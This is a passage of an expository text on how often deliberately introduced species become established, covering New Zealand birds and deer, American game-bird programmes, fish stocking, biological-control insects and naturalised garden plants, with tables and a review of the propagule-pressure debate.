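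Of the 120 bird species in Duncan and colleagues' list, 34 (28%) became established. This per-species rate is nearly three times what the tens rule predicts, but it averages over a very wide range. The table groups the species by the total number of birds released in New Zealand.

| Total birds released | Species | Established | Establishment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 62 | 1 | 2% |
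| 21 to 100 | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| More than 100 | 27 | 20 | 74% |
| Unknown | 8 | 6 | 75% |

The last row follows by subtraction from the other figures. The one success in the first row is the cirl bunting, a close relative of the yellowhammer.

People introduced all these species deliberately, yet the establishment rate was far below the tens rule for the smallest releases and far above it for the largest. The overall rate of 28% therefore depends heavily on how many species the societies released in small numbers. If they had not released the 62 species in the first row, they would have had one fewer success and a rate of 57%.

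The odds of establishing were about 174 times as high for species with more than 100 birds released as for those with 20 or fewer. Related species tend to share traits and fates, so they are not fully independent evidence. When Duncan and colleagues allowed for this, the ratio fell to about 27. Species with a wide natural range from north to south were also more likely to establish. Body size, clutch size and relative brain size had no clear effect.

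Three earlier studies had reached similar conclusions about release numbers. Veltman, Nee and Crawley analysed 79 species in *Correlates of Introduction Success in Exotic New Zealand Birds* (1996), and Green (1997) examined 47. Both used statistical models to compare release numbers with biological traits as predictors of success. Veltman and colleagues found that species that don't migrate succeeded more often, and Green found the same for larger birds and those that lay more eggs. Summarising the New Zealand work, Nee (2002) wrote that biological differences explained surprisingly little and that success depended on how often and in what numbers people introduced a species.

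The third study, Duncan's (1997) *The role of competition and introduction effort*, could not separate the effect of competition from the effect of release numbers. In four New Zealand districts, introduced songbirds succeeded more often when fewer other introduced species were present. Researchers had seen the same pattern in Hawaii and Saint Helena and concluded that competition kept later arrivals out. But in New Zealand, the songbirds that arrived when there were few competitors also tended to be released in greater numbers, so competition may have had little to do with the pattern.

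The establishment rate also depends on which species are counted. Veltman and colleagues listed the nightingale as having failed to establish, but according to Thomson, all but one of the nightingales shipped to New Zealand died on the way, and the last died soon after arrival. Duncan and colleagues left the species out of their list because nobody had released any. For most other species, they had to assume that the birds brought over for acclimatisation were set free.

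### Deer, chamois and other hoofed mammals

Hoofed mammals established much more often than birds. *Propagule Size and the Relative Success of Exotic Ungulate and Bird Introductions* (Forsyth and Duncan, 2001) covers 14 kinds that people brought to New Zealand between about 1851 and 1926, nearly always for hunting. Eleven of them (79%) established, compared with 29 of 79 (37%) in Veltman and colleagues' bird data.

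The three mammals that failed to establish were alpaca, blue sheep and mule deer, with two, three and five animals introduced respectively. The median number introduced for the eleven successful species was 17, but the numbers ranged from four sambar deer to at least 849 red deer. The successful species also had shorter maximum lifespans, so a comparison between species cannot show that the number of animals introduced made the difference.

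Forsyth and Duncan therefore compared separate introductions of the same species to different places. Six species had both successes and failures, and in five of them every successful introduction involved more animals than any failed one. The exception was red deer, for which groups of three both succeeded and failed. Across all species with usable records, all ten introductions of six or more animals succeeded, compared with three of the 16 smaller ones.

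This is better evidence than the totals for birds, because differences between species can't explain it. Differences between places could still explain it if people sent more animals to better sites. Forsyth and Duncan had no data to rule this out, but they point out that successful herds later spread into some areas where smaller introductions had failed, so at least those areas were habitable.

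The apparent threshold of six animals is less certain than the general pattern, because Forsyth and Duncan counted repeated releases at the same site as one introduction. Himalayan tahr, a goat-like animal that established successfully, arrived in groups of five in 1904, eight in 1909 and four in 1919. If the first five would have survived alone, fewer than six animals were enough. Sambar deer also established in two introductions of a single pair each.

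For a given number of animals released, hoofed mammals were much more likely to establish than birds. Forsyth and Duncan offer three possible reasons. People took more care to match hoofed mammals to suitable habitat, New Zealand had no predators of large mammals apart from humans, and adult deer survive better from year to year than most birds. Careful habitat matching may be a benefit of deliberate introduction, but we can't tell from this comparison how much it contributed. The number of individuals needed for a good chance of success depends strongly on the kind of animal.

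### Did numbers cause success?

Michael Moulton and his colleagues have argued since 2011 that the bird records cannot support the conclusions other ecologists have drawn from them. Their main objection is that people often released birds for reasons other than founding a population. A society might keep importing a species because farmers wanted more insect-eaters, or release game birds where the species was already common to give hunters more to shoot. The total number released would then be high because the species had established, rather than the reverse.

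Suppose a society releases 20 birds of each of ten species, and five species establish because the climate suits them. The society then orders and releases another 200 birds of each of those five. The records now show 220 birds released for each species that established and 20 for each that failed. A reader could wrongly conclude that larger releases made success more likely, when numbers had no effect on the outcome. The later yellowhammer shipments to Canterbury could have distorted the records in the same way.

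Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, extended the argument to a worldwide data set of 832 records for 202 bird species. Each record gives the total number of birds released, which in one case is more than four million pheasants, but not the period over which they were released.

They began with the smallest releases, where they expected numbers to matter most. Among records of two to ten birds, success did not increase with the number released. The average success rate for this group was 28%, not reliably different from the 34% for 11 to 100 birds. They then sorted all records into 38 size categories and again found no significant relationship between numbers and success.

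Their own figures suggest otherwise when the 38 categories are merged into four:

| Birds released | Records | Established | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11 to 100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 202 | 104 | 51% |
| More than 1,000 | 95 | 38 | 40% |

Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reanalysed the same 832 records. They found that Moulton and Cropper had not properly allowed for the sizes of their categories, one of which held 227 records and others as few as four. After correcting this, they found a highly significant relationship. Moulton and Cropper had also found a significant relationship when they analysed the records individually, but dismissed it because they considered the assumptions behind that analysis unfounded.

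In the reply's simplest analysis of individual records, a tenfold increase in the number of birds released multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4. When Blackburn and colleagues accounted for each bird's order and family and the place of release, the figure rose to 2.6. Game birds make up about half the records. People released them in very large numbers, but they succeed less often than other birds for any given number released, so analysing them together with other birds without accounting for this difference makes large releases look less effective than they are.

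Even 2.6 is far below the 11.1 that Cassey and colleagues estimated from experiments. One likely reason is that release sizes vary hugely in the historical data. Cassey and colleagues found weaker effects in studies that covered a wider range, probably because releases of more than about 100 individuals add little information.

The reply also disputes the focus on very small releases. Groups of two and of ten are both at high risk of dying out, so their success rates should differ little. When Blackburn and colleagues included releases of up to 49 birds, larger releases succeeded more often.

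The 28% success rate for groups of two to ten is surprisingly high. In New Zealand, only one species in 62 established from a total of 20 birds or fewer. The rates may differ partly because the first counts records and the second counts species. People may also have been more likely to write down a tiny release if it later founded a population.

Statistical corrections don't answer the objection about reversed cause and effect, because a strong relationship between the total number of animals released and success doesn't show which came first. Blackburn and colleagues accept that researchers need to separate releases made before establishment from those made after it. They cite their earlier work on historical records, which found that success did not consistently lead to more releases, and that the number released predicted success among birds that people had released only once.

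The finding on single releases is more important, because nobody could have added to them after the species had established. But people may still have sent larger groups of hardier species, or taken better care of expensive shipments. The experiments described earlier rule out these explanations, at least for insects and other small animals, because the researchers chose how many individuals each population received.

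In another 2015 paper, Pipek and colleagues agree with Moulton's group that earlier researchers used inconsistent numbers for New Zealand birds, but they also found mistakes in the group's own Otago records, which included birds that had gone to other regions or countries. Dated histories like the one for the yellowhammer show how many birds arrived before the first signs of success. Pipek and colleagues think similar histories for every other species would end the argument about numbers, though they call the task Herculean.

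Moulton and Cropper are therefore wrong that their data show no relationship between the number of birds released and success, but they have a stronger case that this number is not the main cause of success or failure. In the reply's own model, the number released accounted for about 12% of the variation in outcomes, while number, type of bird and location together accounted for 48%. Blackburn and colleagues say they never claimed that most introductions fail because people released too few birds.

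### The same birds in different places

The effect of location is clearest when the same species are introduced in different places. Moulton and Cropper (2014) compared songbirds introduced between 1850 and 1900 at four sites in New Zealand, two in Australia and three in the United States, each of which had an acclimatisation society or something similar. Counting each species once per site, they found that 48 of 96 introductions succeeded in New Zealand (50%), 18 of 34 in Australia (53%) and only 3 of 40 in the United States (8%).

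The skylark, the goldfinch and the song thrush established at all six sites in New Zealand and Australia and failed at all three in the United States. The yellowhammer established in Auckland, Canterbury and Otago but failed in Victoria and Cincinnati. At the American sites, only the house sparrow (in Cincinnati and New York) and the starling (in New York) established.

Stress during the voyage is an unlikely explanation, since a ship could cross from England to New York in as little as 12 days. Moulton and Cropper suggest a harsher environment, more competition from native birds, more predators or less skilled handling, but have no evidence to choose between them. They also have no release numbers for Cincinnati. Some of the failures came late, such as that of the skylarks in Brooklyn, which disappeared as the city replaced the farmland.

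Success rates in the worldwide records also varied widely by place. In the 832 records that Moulton and Cropper analysed in 2019, the rate was 53% in Hawaii, 40% in New Zealand, 36% in Australia and 28% in the United States. Game birds made up most of the records in both Hawaii and the United States, so bird type alone does not explain the difference between them. Many of the American game-bird releases were part of later, government-run programmes.

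Duncan and colleagues summarise a 2001 global study by Blackburn and Duncan, which found that birds were more likely to establish at latitudes near the middle of their natural range and in the part of the world they came from, probably because the climate and habitat were more familiar. People who release birds deliberately can choose a suitable place, although the societies picked their birds largely for hunting and insect control.

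Redding and colleagues published a larger global analysis in 2019 that considered species, location and release numbers together. Both sides of the dispute cite it. Moulton and Cropper emphasise its finding that location, including the presence of other introduced species, mattered most. Blackburn, who also worked on the 2019 study, and colleagues agree that the characteristics of the location together explained the most variation, but add that the number of birds released was the strongest single factor. They also argue, from earlier modelling, that many introductions failed because people released birds in places where even a large founding population would have died out.

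## Game birds, fish and insects released by organised programmes

In the twentieth century, government agencies took over much of the work that acclimatisation societies had begun. They employed biologists, bred animals in large numbers and could study a species in its home country before importing it. If planning and care were enough for an introduction to succeed, these programmes should have done much better than the societies.

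### The search for new game birds

The best-known success is the ring-necked pheasant, which comes from China and other parts of Asia. It became established in Oregon after a release in 1881. According to The Outdoor Wire's *Upland Imports*, private enthusiasts and the state government later released tens of thousands more in Montana, where a state bird farm opened in 1929 and soon supported releases of about 15,000 a year. The gray partridge from Europe and the chukar, a partridge from the dry mountains of Asia, also did well in North America.

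In *A Critique Concerning Foreign Game Bird Introductions* (1965), Gullion argued that these birds succeeded because their habitat was already there. Settlers had cleared forest and prairie to grow grains that European farmers had grown for centuries, and the same weeds came with the crops. This farmland reached Oregon's Willamette Valley before the pheasants did. The chukar took hold only in the arid West, generally where cheatgrass, its staple food, was already growing. Gullion openly opposed importing game birds, but New Mexico provided a good test of his argument. Over 7,600 chukars failed completely there, although people had reared and handled them much like the birds that succeeded in Nevada.

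The federal government's Foreign Game Investigation Program, founded in 1948, tried to choose species systematically. State biologists first identified habitats with little game, and federal biologists then studied birds living in similar habitats and climates abroad. By 1968 they had recommended 26 species or subspecies for trial and dropped more than 150 others after a brief look, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *"Foreign Game Investigation" Booklet Issued by Sport Fisheries and Wildlife* (1968). In the booklet's words, eight of the 26 "currently show promise", which is a much weaker claim than saying they were established. One of the eight was the gray francolin, a partridge-like bird. By Gullion's account, it had evidently died out in Nevada by 1964, a year after officials called it promising there.

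*Patterns of success in game bird introductions in the United States* (Moulton et al., 2016) compiles the program's releases of 17 species from the pheasant family. Four species (24%) succeeded in at least one state. The other 13 failed in every state where they were released, many despite numerous releases of large numbers of birds, although several have established in other countries. The four successful species also failed in other states or in other parts of the same state.

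The 24% figure probably overstates the program's success. The 17 species include the pheasant, the gray partridge and the chukar, which supporters of imports were already citing as successes in 1951. If these three are among the four that succeeded, only one of the 14 new species succeeded, or 7%.

The program's aim of filling empty habitats was also hard to achieve. Gullion pointed out that most places in North America without resident game birds are semi-desert or northern forest, where there is little to eat and the few birds that survive have very specialised diets. Most birds released in such places would starve. Nevada instead released most of its 2,300 gray francolins, 600 black francolins and 2,000 sandgrouse in farming valleys that already held the state's densest populations of native quail, which ate the same scarce food. The imported birds apparently disappeared.

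The program ended in 1970, but states kept releasing the birds they still had. Banks (1981), in *Summary of Foreign Game Bird Liberations, 1969-78*, collected reports from 23 states and complained of "regrettably little follow-up". Many of the results were already old when the states sent them in. Failures may therefore be poorly recorded even when a government agency releases the birds deliberately.

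### Chukars in forty states

The chukar is a clearer case for comparing release numbers and locations, because state agencies released this one species across most of the country for a single purpose, hunting. They reported their releases in two surveys, published in 1954 and 1970. Moulton et al. (2015), in *Inconsistencies among secondary sources of Chukar Partridge (Alectoris chukar) introductions*, used the surveys to count about 793,000 birds released in 40 states. Ten of those states now have self-sustaining populations, so the establishment rate per state is 25%. The table shows some of the contrasts.

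| State | Chukars released by 1954 | Chukars released by 1970 | Self-sustaining population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | 3,629 | 7,854 | Yes |
| Nevada | 6,399 | 13,655 | Yes |
| Washington | 7,041 | 50,920 | Yes |
| Utah | 8,666 | 185,911 | Yes |
| Nebraska | 14,750 | 28,142 | No |
| Wisconsin | 43,013 | 43,013 | No |
| Minnesota | 85,000 | 85,000 | No |

Nevada's chukars had established by 1954 from at most 6,399 birds. Minnesota had released 13 times as many by then, but its chukars failed to establish. All ten successful states lie on or west of the continental divide and are drier and more mountainous than the other states. Gullion reported that chukars also failed in parts of Nevada that differed only slightly from the places where they succeeded. He wrote that a few survived in northern Minnesota on mine dumps, where people regularly fed them. A visitor in 1965 could have recorded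 a surviving population there, more than a decade after most of the releases, even though the birds still depended on being fed.

These records support the point Moulton's group made about New Zealand birds, that releases often continue after a species has established. California, Idaho, Nevada and Washington had established chukar populations by 1954 but released another 79,000 birds between them by 1970. Washington released more than 51,000 more between 1970 and 1978.

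But the records don't rule out that releasing more birds helped. In the other six successful states, the chukar's prospects were still uncertain in 1954. Those states went on to release about 56,000 birds each on average, compared with 20,000 in the four where the species had already established. The difference is consistent with agencies still trying to get a population started. Some of the additional birds may have been necessary, although Utah and Oregon account for most of them.

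The rate per release is harder to determine. A 2012 global study of bird introductions by Sol and colleagues includes 38 chukar records that Moulton et al. could match to particular states, at least approximately. Eighteen of the 38, or 47%, count as successes. This is higher than the rate per state, when a rate per release should normally be lower, but the records are incomplete and unevenly divided among states. California has eight releases, all marked as successes, and Utah has 14, all marked as failures, although both states have chukars today. South Dakota counts as a success, although it is not one of the ten states with a lasting population.

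In the same records, none of the 14 releases of 100 birds or fewer succeeded, compared with eight of nine releases of 101 to 1,000 birds and ten of 15 larger ones. All 14 of the smallest releases were in Utah. They may have failed because they were small, which would fit Utah's later success with far more birds, or because people had picked poor sites. Without Utah, these records show no sign that larger releases did better.

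### Japanese quail

The largest clear failure involved the Japanese quail, often called coturnix, a migratory bird that breeds very quickly in captivity. The Missouri Conservation Commission bought 70 pairs in 1955, had 3,600 birds a year later, and passed breeding stock to other states. *Coturnix or Japanese Quail Investigations in the United States* (Stanford, 1957) reports that at least 16 states had started programmes within about three years of first hearing of the bird, and that they released at least 23,000 quail in 1956 and more than 207,000 in 1957.

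Stanford, who worked for the Missouri commission, was alarmed by the speed of the quail releases and warned that if the bird failed, the failure would be "a colossal one". Game departments had advertised the quail as a bird that needed only sufficient numbers to establish itself, and hunters were freeing hundreds more without marking or recording them. Eight states confined their releases to study areas where biologists could follow the birds. Missouri insisted that its release of 20,148 birds in 1957 was a test of whether the species could establish, and expected to have spent over $96,760 by the middle of 1958.

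Kentucky ran one of the more careful studies. Stephens reports in *Coturnix Quail Investigations in Kentucky* that the state released 24,147 quail over three years, usually in groups of 100, across several kinds of farmland and hill country. All the birds had leg bands and nearly all had coloured neck tags. Staff searched with dogs, listened for calls and collected reports from hunters. They found 1,466 dead birds, but most of the others left. In autumn the quail headed mainly south, and hunters shot one in Louisiana, 710 miles from its release site.

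Some of the quail bred. Staff and local people found ten nests and 28 broods, with 117 chicks in all. Yet people reported only two quail on the study areas in the spring of the year after a release, and one may have come from another state. No quail were known to be living in Kentucky when the study ended, and Stephens knew of no established population anywhere in the United States.

Results in Arkansas were similar. James (1972), in *Failure to Establish Feral Coturnix Quail Populations in Arkansas*, describes releases of 1,633 quail on three study areas. Most groups disappeared within a week or two. Birds released in November lasted longer, up to 100 days in an area with many overgrown fields. Season and site therefore affected survival, but not enough to establish a population.

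The number of birds released probably doesn't explain these failures. In the basic model, where each bird succeeds or fails independently, a chance of one in 10,000 per bird would have made success practically certain with 230,000 birds. Either the chance was far smaller or the birds' fates were closely linked, and there are good reasons to think they were linked. Much of the stock came from the same 70 pairs, which were three generations removed from birds shipped from Japan. All the birds belonged to a migratory subspecies, and those released in Kentucky flew south and did not return in any numbers.

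Captive breeding probably lowered each bird's chance of success. Most of Kentucky's birds were between 25 and 48 days old and went straight from heated brooder houses into open fields. Many of the adults were rejects from the breeding flock, and some were blind in one eye or had other injuries. The care they received in captivity allowed 70 pairs to become a quarter of a million birds in under three years, but it did nothing to prepare them for life outside.

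Planned releases of game birds have often failed elsewhere too. HANZAB's *Failed introductions of Galliformes*, part of a handbook of Australian and New Zealand birds, reports that most of the many pheasant-like species brought to those two countries never formed self-sustaining wild populations. Game birds therefore establish less readily than the 50% rate for vertebrates suggests, even though people have chosen them deliberately and released them in greater numbers than almost any other birds.

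### Fish that breed and fish that hatcheries replace

Fish are easier to produce in bulk than birds. Hatchery workers take eggs and sperm from adult fish, fertilise the eggs in trays and raise the young through the stage at which most wild fish die. They then release the young fish into lakes and rivers, often every year. Repeated stocking can therefore keep trout in a lake for decades even if none hatch there, but such a population does not count as established.

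A review by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is unusually useful because it separates these cases. It covers 1,354 introductions of 237 inland aquatic species, mostly fish. Each record normally describes the movement of one species into one country.

| What happened | Introductions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never established, disappeared or fate unknown | 298 | 22% |
| Did not breed in the wild; kept going by artificial breeding or imports | 246 | 18% |
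| Lived only in hot springs or warm water from factories and power stations | 13 | 1% |
| Persisted at low density or in isolated waters | 440 | 32% |
| Established, then declined or disappeared | 36 | 3% |
| Became a significant or dominant part of the local fauna | 321 | 24% |

The fourth and sixth rows add up to 761 established introductions, a rate of 56%. Counting the 246 artificially maintained hatchery stocks as successes too would raise the rate to 74%, and leaving them out altogether would make it 69%. Even the 56% may be too high, because the fourth row includes some populations inside fish farms and, according to the review, its count of failures is a considerable underestimate.

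The small groups in the table show other ways a count can be misleading. The fish in warm factory water need no restocking, but they die out when the factory stops heating the water. Of the 36 populations that established and then declined, people eradicated eight, and five were tropical species that died in unusually cold winters. A survey before those winters would have counted the five as successes.

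The same species can also sustain itself in some places and depend on people in others. Rainbow trout are among the fish that people most often maintain by artificial breeding or imports, but rainbow, brown and brook trout have also formed lasting populations in cold, high-altitude waters in the tropics. Members of the salmon and trout family established in 49 of 67 introductions (73%) to these waters, which have few native fish and a stable climate. Introductions of all kinds to tropical islands had the same success rate (200 of 273), and island waters also tend to have few native freshwater species.

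Fish populations that depend on hatcheries may later start breeding in the wild. Many countries stocked grass carp to eat water weeds and expected to control their numbers because the carp did not breed there. Breeding populations later appeared in the Mississippi and the Danube. A species that has not bred in the waters where it was stocked could therefore still breed later or in other waters if people keep stocking it widely.

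### Did intention help fish establish?

*Global analysis of factors affecting the outcome of freshwater fish introductions* (Ruesink, 2005) examined whether fish establish more often when people intend them to. It used 1,424 cases from FishBase, a database of fish biology, each the first introduction of a species from one country to another. When people intended the fish to establish, 384 of 506 introductions (76%) succeeded. When people farmed or used the fish without stating that they wanted it to live wild, 524 of 918 (57%) succeeded. The odds of establishment were about 2.4 times as high with intention as without it.

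The difference remained after Ruesink accounted for other factors in the 789 cases with complete information. The best statistical model included intention and three other predictors. Omnivores and fish from small-bodied families did better, as did fish taken to countries where more of the native species lived nowhere else. The difference in latitude between the two countries, the number of native fish species and the date of the introduction had no detectable effect.

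This is stronger evidence for an effect of intention than anything in the game-bird records, because both groups of fish come from the same database. However, the comparison is mainly between released and escaped fish. People moved both groups on purpose, so the 57% is not a rate for stowaways or contaminants, and it is far above what the tens rule predicts. A fish farmer may also keep thousands of fish next to a river for years, which gives the fish many chances to escape.

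Ruesink concluded that intentional introductions succeed because they involve higher propagule pressure. This is plausible, but release numbers were not among the predictors, and intention is only a proxy for them. People who want a fish to live wild may also choose better waters, release healthier fish or try again after a failure. Continued stocking may also have made some planned introductions look established. In the FAO review, people were artificially maintaining the fish in nearly one introduction in five. If such cases were misclassified as established more often among intentional releases, recording errors would explain part of the 19-point gap.

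Ruesink's overall rate of 64% is almost the same as the 63% that *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe* gives for aquatic species in six countries. The European study used an FAO database of aquatic introductions, so its agreement with the FAO review is not fully independent confirmation. Fish seem to establish more readily than game birds, but none of these sources counts individual stocking events, so the published rates can't show how often a single release of young fish founds a population.

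### Insects released against pests and weeds

Conservationists usually fear that an introduced species will establish, but classical biological control aims for this. Specialists bring in a natural enemy of a pest or weed and hope that it will establish, so that nobody has to release it again. They normally look for candidates in the region the pest came from, quarantine them and test whether they would also attack crops or native species. Staff then rear the insects that pass and release their offspring where the pest is abundant.

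Such an insect has advantages that few other introduced species share. Specialists know its food is present, have matched it to the climate as well as they can and often release it at many sites. Even so, Vercken and colleagues, citing earlier reviews, put the establishment rate for these programmes at up to 30%, close to the figure of about 33% in the National Academies report. They give the same upper figure of 30% for conservation programmes, which move animals to start or restore wild populations, and 10% for invasive weeds. If the 30% for biological control is a rate per release, three independent releases would give a species a 66% chance of establishing somewhere.

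With establishment rates of about 30%, most attempts still fail despite the expert selection. Vercken and colleagues suggest that planners remove much of the risk of landing somewhere unsuitable, which often kills accidental arrivals, by choosing the release site carefully. The remaining risks are those of small populations, such as bad luck, failure to find mates and inbreeding. The broom psyllids released in New Zealand fit this account, because their host plant grew at the release sites and small groups still failed more often than large ones.

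A shortage of mates doesn't explain why quail and chukars failed to establish, since Minnesota released 85,000 chukars. The insect programmes seem to fail mostly because they release small groups in suitable places, so releasing more insects would help. The bird programmes already release large groups and seem to fail mostly because the places are unsuitable, so releasing more birds would do little.

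Screening may lower the establishment rate for insects. A safe agent eats the target and hardly anything else, so it has little else to eat when the target becomes scarce. Among Ruesink's fish, omnivores established more often. An omnivorous insect might well have a better chance of surviving too, although nobody would want specialists to release one.

Rearing could be another problem, as it was for the quail. The wasps that Vercken and colleagues studied belong to a species used against a sugar-cane pest, but the laboratory had raised them on flour moth eggs. The strain from Taiwan had lived this way since 1987, or many hundreds of generations at nine days each. Long captivity doesn't explain the differences between the strains, because the Vietnamese wasps had been in the laboratory for the shortest time and died out far more often than those from Réunion.

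### Why repeating a failed release rarely helps

Gullion observed that if a few dozen to 200 healthy birds failed to establish, releasing many thousands had not worked any better. A short calculation shows how this could happen even when the number of birds released affects their chance of establishing.

Suppose that half the species an agency tries can live in its state and half cannot. A release of a suitable species succeeds 40% of the time, and a release of an unsuitable one always fails. Before the first attempt, the chance of success is 20%. Each failure makes it more likely that the species is unsuitable:

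| Failed releases so far | Chance that the species is suitable | Chance that the next release succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 15% |
| 5 | 7% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Repeating a failed release a few times is worthwhile, because a suitable species can easily fail once or twice. After ten failures, the species almost certainly cannot live there. Changing the site, the season or the source of the animals could still help, since one of these may have caused the failures.

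A programme's success rate per release depends partly on how long it persists with species that fail to establish. Suppose an agency tries ten species, and two establish on their second release. If it gives up on the other eight after two releases each, its success rate is 2 in 20 releases, or 10%. If it releases each of those eight twenty times without success, the rate falls to 2 in 164, or about 1%. The rate per species is 20% either way. Programmes with public money, a working bird farm and hunters asking for more birds have good reason to continue, so a low rate per release partly reflects their persistence.

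## Plants brought in for cultivation

Unlike the birds that game agencies released to live wild, the shrubs that nurseries import are meant for gardens. A garden shrub establishes only if it escapes, when its seeds or discarded cuttings start a lasting population on untended ground. Botanists call such a plant naturalised.

Garden shrubs can scatter seed for decades while their owners look after them. If every seedling beyond the fence dies one year, the next year's seeds provide another chance to establish a wild population at no cost. Released pheasants are themselves the founders of any population that follows, so if they fail to establish, someone has to pay for another release.

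### A low rate from a very long list

*Factors influencing naturalisation success in horticultural species* (Palit, Downey and Duncan, 2024) puts the number of naturalised plant species worldwide at about 13,000. Most of them came from the estimated 170,000 species that people grow in gardens and parks. Even if all 13,000 had come from this group, under 8% of cultivated species would have naturalised anywhere.

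A low rate can still supply most of a region's naturalised plants, because gardeners import so many species. Here is an invented region:

| How the species arrived | Species brought in | Share that naturalised | Naturalised species |
|---|---|---|---|
| For gardens | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| By accident | 400 | 50% | 200 |

Garden plants make up 500 of the 700 naturalised species, or 71%, although an accidental arrival was ten times as likely to establish as a garden plant. Someone who surveyed only the wild plants could easily mistake the 71% for evidence that garden plants establish readily.

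Many published figures show how invasive plants arrived. Among invasive plants in the United States with a known introduction history, 53% came in as ornamentals, according to an article by Bethany Bradley, an ecologist who studies the plant trade. UC Davis reports that people knowingly introduced about 65% of California's invasive plants. To find out how likely a garden plant is to escape, researchers also need to count the plants that stayed in the garden.

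### Catalogues and planting records

Nursery catalogues are useful here because they list whatever was for sale, whether or not it later escaped. Four studies have used such lists or planting records to work out how many species naturalised.

Palit and colleagues used records from Canberra, a planned city whose government nursery logged what it grew for streets, parks and gardens. *Marketing time determines naturalization of horticultural plants in Florida* (Pemberton and Liu, 2007) took its list from the catalogues of one important early nursery. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025) covers ornamental plants in New Zealand catalogues. *Naturalization of ornamental plants in the United States depends on cultivation* (Kinlock, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has the largest of the four lists, drawn from 319 catalogues and newspaper advertisements from the 48 contiguous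 states.

| Where | Period of the records | Species listed | Share naturalised there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (woody plants only) | about 1840–1990 | 1,439 | 9% |
| Florida | 1886–1930 | 1,908 | 15% |
| New Zealand | over 130 years | 1,395 | 24% |
| United States | 1719–1946 | 3,949 | 41% |

The rate rises with the size of the area, at least partly because a larger area gives each species more places to be counted as naturalised. A species on the Canberra list had to turn up wild inside a rectangle of roughly 43 by 48 km, while one on the American list needed to naturalise in only one of 48 states. Kinlock and colleagues estimate the chance in any given state at 4% or less. If a species had an independent chance of just 1.1% in each state, it would have a 41% chance of naturalising in at least one. States aren't in fact independent, since a plant that escapes in Ohio can spread to Indiana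 by itself. Repeated releases also raise the rate per species by giving each species more chances. The lists differ in other ways too; for instance, the American one includes plants native to one part of the country that gardeners grew in another.

The tens rule predicts that only 1% of planted species will establish, because they must escape first. All four lists are far above that. Palit and colleagues describe Canberra's 9% as in line with the rule, but that figure is a share of all planted species, not just those that escaped. None of the lists shows how many species escaped and then died out, so they can't provide an establishment rate for escaped plants alone. That rate must be at least as high as the percentages in the table, and is probably higher.

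Some of the 128 species counted as naturalised in Canberra may really be casuals, which would make the count too high. The evidence that a species had naturalised was a pressed specimen or, for some species, a photograph or survey record. The researchers removed records marked as cultivated, but a specimen collected in a ditch doesn't prove that the population would last without fresh seed from nearby gardens.

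Canberra's records also include how many of each species were planted, which catalogues don't. Mulvaney, an earlier researcher, picked 23 years at random between 1912 and 1984, counted every woody plant the government nursery recorded in those years, and added data from other nurseries and older sources. After Palit and colleagues removed native and non-woody species, 1,618,435 recorded plantings remained, an average of about 1,100 per species. The chance of naturalising rose most clearly above 5,000 plantings and reached 40% to 50% for the species people had planted most. Palit and colleagues conclude that Canberra's 9% rate results at least partly from what people chose to plant. If the city had planted more of its species in bulk, the rate would presumably have been higher. Small releases also lowered the rate for New Zealand's birds.

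Five thousand is a count of planted trees, while the 10 to 100 that affected establishment in experiments is a count of founders. The founders of a wild population are the few seedlings that survive outside cultivation, and it may take thousands of planted trees to produce them in the right place.

### Fodder, timber and other useful plants

Farming and forestry lie somewhere between horticulture and release. A rancher who sows a foreign grass over open range doesn't water or weed it afterwards, so the grass lives much as a wild plant would. Kinlock and colleagues note that people seeded non-native species for fodder in the eastern and western United States, and that most of the serious invasive annuals in the West are grasses that nobody sold as ornamentals. Their list omits these grasses, so it misses some of the most successful plants that people sowed on purpose.

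*Economic use of plants is key to their naturalization success* combines worldwide databases and provides the broadest evidence on useful plants. Of the plants with a recorded economic use, 41.0% have naturalised somewhere, compared with 2.3% of seed plants with no recorded use. Plants with several uses naturalised more often than plants with only one, and plants grown as animal food or for environmental purposes were overrepresented among naturalised plants.

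The paper goes too far in taking the gap as a sign that intentionally introduced plants are very likely to naturalise. Most wild plants with no use to anyone have probably never left their native region, so they have had no chance to naturalise elsewhere. The 2.3% is low mainly for that reason, and the figures can't be used to compare useful and useless plants once both have arrived. Botanists may also know more uses for plants that already grow all over the world.

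### Time on sale and number of places

The basic formula for founding a population also works for garden plants if the number of animals released is replaced by the number of plants multiplied by the years they are grown. Suppose each garden shrub has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of starting a lasting wild population. If people grow 100 of them for 50 years, the total is 5,000 plant-years, and the species has a 5% chance of naturalising. If they grow 1,000 shrubs for the same period, the chance is 39%.

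In this model, doubling the number of years has the same effect as doubling the number of gardens. In reality, extra gardens should help more than extra years, just as releases at several sites succeed more often than repeated releases at one.

Fertakos and Bradley (2024), in *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion*, found that the number of places selling a species predicted establishment better than the time since its introduction. A species sold in as few as eight places was likely to establish. *Under pressure*, a summary of the study, gives the sample as 11,408 species sold between 1719 and 1978. Kinlock and colleagues found that time mattered and that the number of catalogues had a particularly strong effect. The two studies are not fully independent, because the *Historical plant sales (HPS) database* (2023), a record of the American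 trade, draws partly on the same book of old catalogues that Kinlock and colleagues used.

Eight places is also a much bigger number than it sounds, because a single nursery may sell a popular hedge plant to thousands of customers. Before the First World War, many American nurseries already sold by mail or through travelling agents.

In Florida, 70% of the plants sold for 30 years or longer naturalised, according to the US Department of Agriculture's research agency (USDA ARS). Pemberton considers the length of time on sale the most important factor. Of the 1,908 species on Pemberton and Liu's whole list, 15%, or about 286, naturalised. If the 70% refers to the same list, at most about 410 of those species can have stayed on sale for 30 years or longer.

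Nurseries keep selling plants that thrive and soon drop those that disappoint customers by dying in their first Florida winter, so 30 years on sale is partly a measure of how well a plant suits Florida. Plants sold for that long also tended to arrive early. The catalogues end in 1930, so a plant with 30 years of sales had been in the state since about 1900 and had a century to escape before Pemberton and Liu checked it against a 2006 plant atlas.

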